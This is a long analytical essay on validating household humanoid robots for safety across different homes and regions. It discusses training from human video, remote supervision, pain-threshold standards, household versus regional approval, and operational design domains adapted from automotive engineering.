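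This supports the developers' faith in variety, but it complicates the idea that a company can get that variety by buying video. In these experiments, human video did little for a robot that had not already worked in many scenes. For the spice rack and the dresser, the team also filmed the human data in the same home where it later tested the robot. The gain shows that video of a home helps a robot in that home. It does not show whether video from a thousand homes in Chennai would help in a home that was not filmed. The team also did not try to estimate how far each hand was open, so the robot had to learn from robot data alone when to close its gripper, which is an important part of lifting a pan off a loose burner.

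Figure's experience points to a larger role for human video. Its Helix 2.5 model started from random settings and learned from Index before Figure trained it on particular chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that this first stage raised success in unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 per cent. Scale may explain why Figure's result differs from that of Kareer's team, which used 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of its four main tasks. Index takes in the team's total of 14 hours in about half a minute. Perhaps enough human video can provide some of the benefit that π0.5 got from varied robot data, but the experiments by Figure and Kareer's team differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

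Some in the industry doubt that mass filming will remain the best approach. Antioch, a start-up that raised $32 million days after the launch of Index, argues that detailed simulation is cheaper and that most robot companies could not afford an operation of Figure's size, according to Exame. Puneet Jindal, a founder of the data firm Labellerr AI, calls human video a "no-brainer" for the next three years, but he told CNN that even robotics labs do not know what data they will need in 12 months.

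### What a remote supervisor can and cannot catch

The developers also argue that a robot with gaps in its training can still be safe if a person is in charge. 1X and Tau arrange this supervision very differently.

NEO works alone by default. According to SMARTmania, a 1X employee can connect only for a session that the owner has scheduled, and the owner must admit the employee by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. Owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. These rules protect privacy, but they mean that no remote expert is watching while NEO does its everyday chores. The sessions get hard jobs done and the robot learns from them, but they do little to guard against its mistakes at other times.

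Tau's supervision is closer to a safeguard. CBS News reports that its technicians look through the robot's cameras during a cleaning, step in when it gets stuck, and watch that people and robots do not get too close to each other.

A person watching in this way can catch mistakes that take several seconds to unfold and that can be recognized only by understanding the scene. Rajalingam's example is a robot that tidies a playroom and cannot tell a doll from a baby. An attentive technician would see the difference and stop the robot. The technician might also notice a child's foot sticking out from under bedding that the robot has mistaken for laundry.

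Falls happen much too quickly for a remote technician to intervene. A rigid rod as tall as NEO, tipping over from 10 degrees off vertical, hits the floor in about one second. The technician would have to notice, decide and act in that time over a video link that adds delay, and by then it may be too late for any command to restore the robot's balance. NEO nearly fell at the dishwasher even though a person was steering it. Contact can be just as sudden. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, warned that a humanoid may pinch someone who tries to pick it up. Only the robot's own sensors, motors and padding can respond quickly enough.

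A lost connection leaves a machine with no supervisor, as with the remotely steered car at the roadworks. If Tau's technicians activate the robot's safety mode over the same link that carries the video, they can't activate that mode once the link fails.

An operator can also misjudge what they see. One of 1X's experts in the United States, guiding NEO around the family with the gas ring, would see a hose on the floor but might not know that moving the burner can strain it, or that the shoes by the door must stay there. Blurred faces would make it harder to tell that the family was upset. The privacy settings also suit a home with separate rooms for cooking and sleeping. If a family cooks, eats and sleeps in one room, putting the sleeping area off limits would also keep the robot out of the kitchen.

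### Why footage from a country is not a test there

If Index contained 10,000 hours of video from southern India, Figure would have good reason to expect its robot to cope better there than a robot trained only in California. But Figure would still not know how well its robot coped.

Rajalingam found that only about half of the footage contractors submit is usable, and if dim or cramped kitchens fail the quality checks more often, the filters will remove the homes that differ most from the rest. The videos also show people in their own kitchens, who seldom knock the burner over, so there may be little footage of what to do when it slides. A robot with different hands, a different reach and no sense of smell may also fail at a task that appears thousands of times in its training videos.

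Figure collects its data worldwide, but all 30 homes in its published test were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The result shows that Index helps a robot in Californian homes, but not how well the same robot would work in Chennai, where some of the people who train such robots live.

### Learning from the first customers

Developers can reply that no test before sale will find every danger, but that use in homes will. This is partly right. Suppose that 10,000 robots, the yearly capacity that 1X gives for its factory, each do five chores a day, and that one chore in 100,000 scalds someone. A trial of 1,000 chores would almost certainly miss the danger. The robots in homes would scald someone every two days on average. The company would soon have enough cases to study, but someone would have been burned in each.

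Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 agree to provide data from their homes, because the company cannot improve the robot without it. According to SMARTmania, 1X promises that the robot will also work for owners who refuse. An adult who pays $20,000 for a product they know is unfinished can fairly make that choice, but children, guests and live-in carers have not made it. A buyer in a country that the robot reaches two years later may reasonably think the experimental phase is over, although it is just beginning for homes like theirs.

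Footage from inside homes can leak. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had consented to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela who labelled the pictures shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social-media groups. The companies involved called this a breach of contract. If stories like this make owners in some countries refuse to share data more often than owners elsewhere, the robot will improve more slowly in those countries.

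Developers have better replies than the appeal to consent. They limit what an early robot may do, as 1X does by blocking cooking, so that the first households face fewer of the worst hazards. They also expect robots to need less human help as the models improve. 1X says that its video-generating model already lets NEO act across countless scenarios, though SMARTmania reports that the model needs 12 seconds of computing to plan 5 seconds of movement and still has trouble with pouring. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Finally, data buyers already pay extra for data from homes in the market they plan to enter first, and they could do the same for the next market. That reply is persuasive for Germany or Japan but weaker for places where few people could afford the robot.

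The most promising reply would be to treat supervised release as the regional test. Technicians who watch every session can count how often they step in, and a company could keep them in each new country until they stepped in as rarely as they do at home. The count would miss falls and sudden contacts that supervisors are too slow to prevent, but it would provide evidence from real local homes at little extra cost. Tau's plans do not yet include such a condition. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that Tau will phase out its technicians once the robots are more self-sufficient, probably in 2028 or 2029. Tau aims to be in other countries by 2028, so its first foreign customers might have a supervisor for a year or less.

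## The case for judging each household rather than each region

Regional gates and supervised launches are both ways to test whether a robot is ready for a country. But a robot works for one family at a time, and families on the same street can differ widely. One may have a toddler and a spiral staircase, while another may be a retired couple in a bungalow. Someone can therefore agree that household robots need safeguards and still think a region is the wrong unit to judge.

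### Safety between the robot and the people around it

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, gives one argument for this view in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee points out that a robot changes what a person does, and that the person's reaction then changes what the robot perceives and does next. In Lee's view, safety therefore "emerges from the relationship" rather than being a fixed property of the machine.

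Suppose a robot carrying washing meets an old man with a walking frame in a corridor. He slows down, the robot's software classifies this as giving way, and the robot keeps coming. He steps back in alarm and falls, although nothing has touched him. A younger person would have squeezed past. A test that counted only collisions and completed deliveries would record a success in both cases.

Engineers might respond by narrowing the conditions in which the robot may work. Lee thinks this defeats the purpose, because a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic robot. Homes normally contain old people, children, visitors, pets and clutter. The argument is persuasive about limits on people, since a family can't be expected to send an elderly relative out whenever the robot works. It is less persuasive about limits on tasks, because a robot that folds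 washing but may not cook is still of some use.

Lee also says that the training data already reflect the diversity of domestic life, because companies pay people around the world to film their chores. But those films show people working with no robot in the room. A robot can learn from them what a kitchen in Chennai looks like, but not how someone with a walking frame reacts when a robot comes down the corridor. This gap strengthens Lee's main point.

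### Whose body counts as normal

Lee adds that somebody has to decide whose gait sets the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk goes into the requirements. Standards committees make these choices whether or not they discuss them. Lee says the groups working on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, do not systematically include older adults. The revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by mid-2026.

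Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2023), in *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization*, found that the 2014 edition lacks safeguards for children, pregnant women and older adults. They also argue that it neglects fear of falling, perhaps because engineers have traditionally thought of safety as physical. They studied leg exoskeletons, so some of their findings will not apply to a robot that moves around a room on its own. However, the old man in the corridor could be afraid of falling with either machine.

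Safety limits on how hard a robot may bump into someone depend on which people were tested. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that work beside people, limits contact at 29 places on the body so that a bump does not go beyond the onset of pain. According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, some of these limits come from a study of 100 people, and the rest are preliminary estimates from the literature. In their own tests on 112 people, they found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. Their formula gives the limit for any percentile of a mixed group of workers, but someone still has to choose the percentile and the mix.

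Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a weight at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. Few women had applied, and the team excluded people with chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma. The team set the limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds, so a blow at the limit would hurt about three-quarters of such men. That rule may be defensible for a factory with young, fit workers, but it can't be assumed to protect an 80-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones.

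### How far Lee's argument supports a household gate

In the interview, Lee calls for a better standard that would require engineers to ask which human states a robot will encounter and whether it remains safe across all of them. Lee does not propose approving robots home by home. A maker could meet such a standard before sale by testing the robot with people of many ages and abilities, without visiting any buyer's home.

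The argument partly supports assessing individual households. If safety depends on who is in the room, a certificate that names only a country leaves out much of the relevant information. An assessor who visits can see that a resident uses a walking frame, and could slow the robot down or keep it out of the corridor.

But Lee's reasoning also counts against relying on a single visit. People's relationship with the robot changes as they get used to it, fall ill or have guests, so a home that was safe during the visit may become unsafe later. Checking each household could also lead makers back to designing robots for healthy adults, which Lee objects to. If a maker may refuse any home with a frail resident, it has little reason to make the robot safe for frail people, who are among those who most need help. A household check therefore fits Lee's argument only if makers must also show that the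 robot is safe with a wide range of people.

### Good and bad homes in the same region

The other argument for judging households is statistical, since homes within a region differ in income, building type, and residents' ages and disabilities. A robot can pass validation for a region and still be dangerous in some homes there, or be refused and kept out of homes where it would work well.

*OK-Robot* (2024) gives an idea of how much results vary from home to home. It describes an early system that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in ten New York homes. The robot succeeded in 58.5 per cent of 171 attempts, ranging from 5 out of 17 in the worst home to 14 out of 17 in the best. With so few attempts in each home, luck and the choice of objects probably explain part of the gap. The researchers then tidied each home in two rounds, moving objects within easier reach and removing those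 that the robot could confuse. After the second round, the robot succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts in the formerly worst home and 9 of 10 in the formerly best. Clutter seems to explain much of the difference between the two homes, and because it varies from day to day, a family that tidied before an assessor came could pass a check that it would fail a week later.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test a language model that controlled a robot and a home's connected devices. The model passed 60.3 per cent of tasks in the house designed for the benchmark, but only 42.0 per cent of the same mix of tasks in ten homes built from Swiss apartment plans, even though a scripted program had shown that every task was possible. In seven of eight homes, the model switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, a mistake it had not made in the main run of tests in the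 original house. In another home, it failed to find a mug because it left the office light off.

The pass rate in the Swiss homes ranged from 4 out of 17 tasks to 8 out of 15, but ten homes in which the model had the same 42 per cent chance of passing each task would usually differ by about as much. The fall from 60 to 42 per cent is more informative, and ElMallah and colleagues conclude that developers need to test on many homes. This supports using large samples, which a regional test could provide, rather than making a decision about each house.

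Neither experiment compared regions. They show that a robot's success in one home, or its average across homes, poorly predicts its success in the next, but not whether two homes in New York differ as much as a home in New York and one in Chennai. They also leave out most of the differences raised in the objection. No published study appears to compare a household robot's success in richer and poorer homes in one country, or in the homes of disabled and non-disabled people.

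Image recognition results hint that household income matters. *STAMP* (2026) includes results on Dollar Street, a set of 1,600 pictures from households in four world regions with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841. Better models were more accurate for every income group, but they improved more on pictures from richer homes. The pictures come from different countries, so the result doesn't separate the effect of income from that of location. It also covers only recognition, and a robot that recognises an object may still fail to handle it.

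### When a household check beats a regional rule

Whether household checks would do better than a regional rule depends heavily on their accuracy. Suppose 1,000 families in each of two regions want a robot (all numbers here and in the table are invented). The robot would be safe and useful in 950 of the homes in region A and 600 of those in region B. A regional rule that requires 90 per cent of homes to be suitable would allow sales in A and forbid them in B. The table compares this rule with household checks that classify either 90 or 80 per cent of homes correctly.

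| Rule | Unsuitable homes that get a robot | Suitable homes refused one |
|---|---|---|
| Regional rule only | 50 | 600 |
| Household check, 90% correct | 45 | 155 |
| Household check, 80% correct | 90 | 310 |
| Regional rule, then a 90% correct check | 5 | 695 |

The more accurate check refuses fewer suitable homes than the regional rule and puts robots in fewer unsuitable ones. The less accurate check refuses about half as many suitable homes as the rule but puts robots in almost twice as many unsuitable ones. In this example, a check protects people better than the regional rule only if it is wrong about fewer than one home in nine. Nobody has shown that an assessor can predict how a robot will behave in a home that reliably.

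Requiring both regional validation and a household assessment keeps the robot out of nearly all unsuitable homes, but it also denies the robot to the most families. A regulator's choice therefore depends on how it weighs an injury in one home against denying a robot to another. Accepting many refusals is reasonable when the likely injury is a scalded child, but the regional rule is hard to defend when the likely failure is a badly folded shirt.

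A compromise would be to report results by type of home and user as well as by country. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) recommends breaking down a humanoid's results by user group and documenting which populations appear in its training and test data. A buyer could then see that the robot had worked with wheelchair users but not in homes with stairs. This helps only with groups that someone has thought to record.

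### Countries where testing does not pay

A regional gate could also be unfair to poorer countries. A maker needs roughly as many test homes to measure a success rate in a country of 2 million people as in one of 200 million, because the precision of the estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. If a regional test cost $2 million and the maker earned $2,000 on each robot (both figures are invented), it would have to sell 1,000 robots to pay for the test. The maker could probably sell that many in Germany, but it might not in a small, poor country and so would skip it, much as some drug companies skipped Japan. Some of the people whose videos trained the robot might then live in countries where it isn't sold.

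Defenders of the gate can say that people lose nothing if they can't buy an unsafe machine, but nobody knows whether the robot is unsafe in those regions. They can also say that few families in poor countries could afford $20,000, though that point will weaken if prices fall. Liu and colleagues list unequal access, alongside bias, among the ethical failures of humanoids. Their framework also calls for separate results for each group, and the cost of those results could help keep a maker out of a small market.

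Household checks avoid this fixed cost. Fifty buyers need only fifty checks, though a trained assessor has to be available nearby. But the checks may instead exclude poorer families within each country, if cramped rooms, bad light and uneven floors make their homes more likely to fail. Tenants may not be allowed to fix any of these problems.

There are several ways to keep a regional gate without abandoning small markets. Makers could share test sites and split the cost. The EU-funded EUROBENCH project ran a shared site for exoskeletons at a hospital in Madrid, where Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch spent two weeks, and supplied visiting teams with a machine and two volunteers. South Korea is setting up a safety certification centre for humanoids. 황 (2026), in *LG전자, 한국로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 경쟁력 강화*, reports that LG will help build the centre's evaluation system and plans to seek pilot certification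 for its own robot, CLOiD. LG has expertise in robots, but it would be helping to design a test that its own product has to pass.

A shared site also tends to be a standard room, which Lee warned about. Two volunteers cannot represent a country either. A public body could instead recruit a panel of real homes and let every maker test in them for a fee. This would be more realistic, but someone would have to pay and insure the families, and a country with few expected buyers would still struggle to attract makers willing to pay the fee.

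Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results from another. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that matching national standards let companies enter several markets without redesigning their robots. She was discussing a standard that experts from 17 countries are writing for industrial robots that must keep their balance. Other countries can adopt it, but they will have had no say in whose gait it assumes. Similarly, when the EU harmonised the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, that edition replaced any competing national standards, so EU countries inherited its gaps for children and older adults.

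Recognising another region's certificate saves money because nobody repeats the test in local homes, so it is safe only where the homes are alike in the ways that matter. Neighbouring countries with similar housing could reasonably pool their samples. But if a country with homes like southern India's accepted a Californian certificate, a robot could meet the country's validation requirement without being tested in similar homes.

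Governments could also pay for trials themselves. South Korea plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 humanoids in 2027 while officials draft guidelines for evaluating their safety and performance (김, 2026, *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*). If some of those robots went to ordinary homes, the state could collect evidence that no single maker would pay for. But at NEO's price, 1,700 robots would cost $34 million. A poor country's health ministry could find many better uses for that money, and a foreign donor might agree. A government that wants to build up a robot industry may also be reluctant to publish bad results.

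Conditional approval would let a maker start selling, and earn some money, before it had full local evidence. A regulator might allow 200 robots, with cooking blocked, and permit more only if the maker reported every injury and the results were good. But 200 robots doing five chores a day would complete only about 180,000 chores in six months. If one chore in 100,000 scalded someone, there would be about a one-in-six chance that nobody was scalded in that time. The regulator would then approve wider sales without knowing about the danger.

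The scheme also needs a regulator that can check the reports and order robots switched off, and the countries most likely to need conditional approval may not have one. The first buyers in those countries would face risks that families in richer countries avoid because makers can afford to test there first. Limiting the early robots to chores in which a mistake does little harm would be fairer, but families would then wait longer for help with cooking or lifting.

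## Whether a home's operating conditions can be written down

Regional tests, household checks and limits on chores all require the maker to state the conditions in which its robot works. Carmakers have a method for doing this, and some of it applies to homes.

### How engineers write an ODD for a road vehicle

To write an operational design domain (ODD), engineers start with a tree of attributes. Scenery, one of the three groups in ISO 34503, includes road types such as motorways and side streets. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* adds British guidance with further examples.

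The engineers then mark the permitted values on each branch. The entry *operational design domain* in an online transport vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good. Some limits are conditional because one attribute affects another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's tightest possible turn, which depends on its speed.

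ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers that writes development standards, separates the tree from the language that engineers use to draw the boundary. The tree can never be exhaustive, because unforeseen things can appear on roads. But the description must place every attribute in the tree clearly inside or outside the domain, and each attribute must be measurable. An ODD can therefore be complete only relative to a particular tree. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its language, OpenODD, in April 2025. OpenODD can also describe a vehicle's current conditions, which software can compare with the ODD.

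Cars get outside help with that comparison. The NDS Association, which writes standards for digital maps, describes a server that continuously evaluates ODD attributes using data from roads and other vehicles, while the car also evaluates them on board. Household robots lack this help because nobody maintains a comparable map of a family's kitchen.

### A sample specification for a home

There appears to be no standard attribute tree for homes. The table sketches one for the Californian robot doing a single chore, lifting a pan off the cooker and carrying it to where the family eats. All the limits are invented. "Robot" means the robot could plausibly check the attribute with ordinary cameras and force sensors, and "owner" means the owner could declare it.

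| Branch | Limit | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Doorways at least 80 cm wide | Robot |
| Building | No step higher than 2 cm on the route | Robot |
| Building | Nobody sleeps in the room used for cooking | Owner |
| Floor | Wood, tile or short carpet | Robot |
| Floor | Nobody lying under bedding near the route | Neither |
| Appliances | Built-in hob, gas or electric | Owner |
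| Appliances | Any gas hose free of cracks along its whole length | Neither |
| Objects | Pan and contents under 3 kg | Robot |
| Objects | Pan handle will not come loose | Neither |
| People and animals | No child under 12 in the household | Owner |
| People and animals | No animal in the room | Robot |
| People and animals | Nobody nearby who is likely to fall if startled | Neither |
| Task | Lift, carry and put down, with no frying | Robot |
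| Supervision | An adult awake in the home | Owner |
| Supervision | Working link to a remote operator | Robot |
| Conditional limit | If the contents are above 60°C, nobody within 1.5 m | Robot |

The robot could check eight of these 16 limits itself, although it would sometimes make mistakes. The owner can answer for another four, but those answers describe the home only on the day they are given, and "no child under 12" no longer holds when a neighbour brings a toddler round. Neither the robot nor the owner can establish the remaining four, which include the hose and the sleeper under the bedding, two of the hazards that distinguish this family's home from the Californian ones.

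If nobody can measure a condition, an engineer can replace it with a cruder one that the robot can see. For example, the engineer could write "no cloth on the floor" in the ODD instead of "nobody lying under bedding". But then the robot wouldn't work whenever someone dropped a towel, and it could never tidy a bedroom.

The level of detail matters too. Felske and colleagues use the restrictive mode by default, but once the engineer mentions an attribute, all its unmentioned subtypes count as inside the domain. Writing "gas cooker" would therefore include the free-standing ring, while writing "built-in hob" would exclude it.

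In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for vision-language-action models, changes to the structure and appearance of a scene reduced safety far more than ordinary changes in the wording of an instruction. A household ODD therefore probably needs more detail about layout and lighting than about how people phrase requests. Weaker models in the benchmark also failed more dangerously, so a maker can't assume that a robot will do nothing when it can't handle a situation.

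### A million combinations

Suppose the maker keeps only ten attributes and allows four values for each. The cooker, for instance, might be a built-in gas hob, an electric hob, an induction hob or a free-standing ring. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes a trial, one robot would need almost 20 years of continuous work to try each combination once. Adding an eleventh attribute with four values would increase that to about 80 years.

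Software testers often deal with this by covering every pair of values, on the assumption that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for 720 in all. Each trial covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 16 trials are necessary. A standard construction covers all 720 in 32 trials, which the robot could finish in under six hours, not counting the time needed to rearrange the kitchen.

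A test of 32 trials can miss a danger that requires three conditions together, such as a free-standing ring, a hose across the robot's path and a person lying on the floor. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values, so the test can include at most half of them.

It is also poor at catching failures that happen only some of the time. Each type of cooker would appear in eight of the 32 trials. If the robot dropped one pan in 50 when using a ring, testers would have only a 15 per cent chance of seeing a drop. Conventional software usually repeats its mistake when a tester repeats the conditions, but a robot may succeed seven times with the same pan and drop it on the eighth.

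The 32 trials also don't meet Wiesbrock's requirement that a test set reflect how often each condition occurs, since they would include as many free-standing rings as induction hobs even for a town with hardly any rings. Pairwise testing is still a way to look for bad combinations with few tests before a larger trial, but a buyer can't use the results to judge how reliable the robot is.

### Drawing the boundary from data

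Engineers could also let the data set the limits. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, start from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. Each record is a point *x* whose coordinates are measurements, such as altitude and speed. Their method has four main steps:

1. Software removes duplicate records and centres a bell-shaped curve on each remaining point. The height of curve *i*, written *αᵢ*(*x*), is 1 at its own point and falls towards 0 with distance. Curves are wider where the points lie close together.
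2. It combines the curves into one score, *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)). The score is close to 1 near recorded points and close to 0 far from all of them.
3. If engineers supply examples of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the software narrows the most influential curves until the score at each example drops below a set limit.
4. The software uses records that it held back to choose a threshold *ζ* that would exclude no more than a chosen share of similar records, such as 10 per cent. Conditions with *α*(*x*) ≥ *ζ* count as inside the ODD.

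The team tried this on artificial data and on a system under development that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The aircraft data had 622,110 recorded states for the part that handles vertical movement and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The team already knew the true ODD, so it could check the result. More than 99 per cent of the test points that the method accepted lay inside the true ODD. But at the 10 per cent setting, it accepted only 59 per cent of the points inside the true vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of either.

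A simpler approach would draw a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around all the data, but this can enclose empty regions in the middle. When the team cut a region out of the aircraft data, the hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent once it had examples of what to exclude.

This method is attractive for household robots because the ODD would follow the coverage of the data. A company could no longer declare "all homes" after recording in one city, and a kitchen with a free-standing ring would fall outside a domain built from Californian records. But Christensen and colleagues warn that their method shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If Californian families often let toddlers wander under the robot's arm, that situation would fall inside the domain. A suitable home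 unlike any recorded one would fall outside it, and the aircraft results suggest that such mistakes could be common.

The method also needs a measure of the distance between conditions, which is obvious for two altitudes but not for a rolled-out mattress and a bed frame. Sparse data are a further problem. In an artificial test with five dimensions and a fixed threshold, the region that the method drew overlapped the true one by at most 3 per cent under its default setting and by up to 59 per cent under another. A home would need many more than five dimensions. The team did not test the method on household robots, or on data from any setting other than the one that supplied the records.

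### Adding how often each condition occurs

Wiesbrock accepts that experts will write the tree and adds probabilities to it. The tree divides all possible situations into classes, such as "snow, very cold, foggy". Estimating the frequency of every class directly would be impractical, so the modeller first enters how often each value occurs on its own, for example how often it snows in Germany, and then describes the dependencies between values, for example that it doesn't snow when it is warm. An algorithm finds a joint distribution that fits these frequencies and dependencies as closely as possible. Testers draw their cases from it at random, so common situations appear in the test more often than rare ones.

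Dependencies between conditions could matter a great deal in homes. Suppose 10 per cent of homes in a region have a free-standing cooking ring and 10 per cent have people sleeping in the room used for cooking (both figures are invented). If the two are unrelated, 1 per cent of homes have both. If both result from living in a single room, as many as 10 per cent of homes could have both, and a test based on the lower figure would include far too few of the most dangerous kitchens.

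With a distribution, the maker can also calculate when to stop testing. To estimate a failure rate of about *p* to within ±*d*, Wiesbrock uses *n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)²*p* independent trials, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,540 trials, compared with the 32 that cover every pair. To estimate the rate for homes with a ring as well, the maker can restrict the distribution to those homes and repeat the calculation.

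Wiesbrock's example models a railway line as three to seven stretches of track, each with a length and a curve, and adds signals, road crossings, weather, a train and two cars. Some of its frequencies are placeholders, such as a 10 per cent share for urban lines and 40 per cent for freight. The AI-LOK research project used a version that Wiesbrock calls rudimentary to produce prototype test cases for an object detector. Wiesbrock gives no failure rate for that detector and leaves a thorough trial for later. The method has not been tested on household robots.

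Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of the railway frequencies. A census may count cooking fuels and rooms, but it probably doesn't record where families unroll their bedding. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did much better than combinatorial selection, so a survey of a few hundred homes might be enough to start with. The survey would also give regional validation a more exact meaning, since a maker could use the same tree in California and Tamil Nadu with different frequencies.

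### Asking a model whether the room qualifies

However the maker writes the ODD, the robot has to notice when conditions fall outside it. Training a separate detector for every attribute would take enormous effort. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could recognize these attributes without special training.

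The team, several of whom work for Volkswagen, collected ten pictures of each of 232 road conditions. The conditions covered signs, markings, scenery, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs. Each picture had one main label, and the team scored the model on recall, the share of pictures for which it named that label.

The instructions had a large effect on the score. Given all 232 conditions as a single list, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.40. When the team split the job among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for markings, and had each write out its reasoning, the score rose to 0.73. Asking the model to check its own answer lowered the score to 0.36. Asking it to identify the type of road first, and then consider only conditions that suited that type, lowered it to 0.22, because an early mistake carried through to all the later steps. A household robot that classified a room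 as a kitchen and then stopped considering beds could make the same kind of error in a one-room home.

With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo 0.45. Results were better on Mapillary Vistas, a set of street scenes with fewer and more familiar categories. GPT-4o found 92 per cent of the labelled objects there, and 82 per cent of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98 per cent, but only 71 per cent of its detections were correct.

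Ünal and colleagues conclude that 0.73 is too low for a car to rely on a model alone. They see more promise in checking routes beforehand, with people catching the errors. The household equivalent would be a scan of the home before the robot starts work. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The best instructions required about 24,500 tokens (fragments of text) per picture and sending the picture to the model five times, which would be slow and costly for a robot that has to keep checking.

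The study did not test homes, which would be harder in some ways. The team chose pictures that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, and drew its signs and infrastructure from the European Union, Britain and the United States. A model used in Chennai might have the same gaps as the robot it is supposed to monitor. If it missed free-standing rings as often as the best models missed road conditions, about one home in four with a ring would pass. Repeating the check would help little if the model couldn't recognize a ring. Each false alarm could also stop the robot while it was holding a hot pan. Cameras also would not show a crack on the underside of a hose.

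### When the task changes the home

A household robot can change the conditions it operates in, for example by wetting a floor when it mops, whereas a car barely changes the road. Felske and colleagues describe such changes in farming with "condition-dependent variables", which each have a starting value, a trigger and an end value. A stubble field becomes a cultivated field when the cultivator passes over it, and a crop 70 cm high becomes 20 cm high when it meets the cutter bar. A household version would specify that mopping makes a dry floor wet, and that the robot may not carry soup across it until it has dried.

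The task also determines which conditions matter. Moist grain doesn't affect driving a combine harvester, but it can stop the harvest. Similarly, the cooker matters for a robot that is cooking but not for one that is only vacuuming.

Felske and colleagues use an invented tractor that tills stubble to show how an ODD is developed. Their first draft covers fields throughout Europe at any hour, unless it is raining or snowing. They then imagine particular scenes and check whether the tractor could cope. After considering a field in the foothills of the Alps, they exclude slopes steeper than 10 per cent. After considering a snowy field, they exclude snow and frozen ground. They also exclude people 2 metres or taller, because the software might mistake someone that tall at the edge of the field for a tree.

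In the next round they narrow the region from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would be too complex. They also require at least 50 metres of visibility and choose a single implement for the tractor to pull.

The limits are made up, but the example shows how quickly an honest check can shrink a domain. Excluding someone on paper does not keep them away from the robot, whereas a farmer could at least fence the field. A robot maker that excluded frail residents would also face Lee's objection to robots that are safe only around healthy adults.

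### Narrow enough to test, broad enough to sell

Several limits can together exclude most homes, even if each one admits most of them. If ten unrelated limits each admitted 90 per cent of homes, only 35 per cent of homes would satisfy all ten. If each limit admitted 80 per cent, the share would fall to 11 per cent. A home that met every limit in the morning could also fail one by the afternoon.

Robots can work in very narrow domains. Robohub's *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build* describes a robotic kitchen, already on the market at the time, in which every pan and ingredient is in its expected place and no people get in the way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that robot vacuum cleaners are reliable because their task is fixed. People want a general-purpose robot because its tasks aren't fixed. The same paper's example is a request to prepare the living room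 for guests but leave the children's puzzle on the table. The request leaves out which objects to move, where they belong and when the job is finished, so nobody could have listed the conditions for it in advance.

The main difficulty with requiring ODDs for household robots is that tests will cover only a small part of a domain broad enough to attract buyers. If the maker narrows the domain enough to test it properly, few families may qualify or find the robot useful.

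A possible compromise is a separate ODD for each chore, just as a car has one for each automated feature. The family with the gas ring could then have a robot that folds clothes but isn't allowed to cook. There would also be fewer combinations to test. If each chore depended on five attributes with four values each, it would have 1,024 combinations, and 20 chores would have 20,480 in total, about 2 per cent of the original million.

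Customers placed early reservations for NEO even though it would initially be blocked from cooking. This suggests that such a robot could sell, but many of them may have expected the restriction to be temporary.

Some conditions would recur in every chore, because the robot has to cross the same rooms among the same people each time. The maker would need a common ODD for moving around the home, plus further conditions for each chore. The common ODD would have to deal with the sleeper under the bedding. Chores also affect each other, as when the robot mops a floor before carrying something across it. Twenty chores form 380 ordered pairs, and somebody would have to work out which are dangerous. A request like the one about the living room combines several chores, so the robot would have to split it up correctly before it could determine which limits applied.

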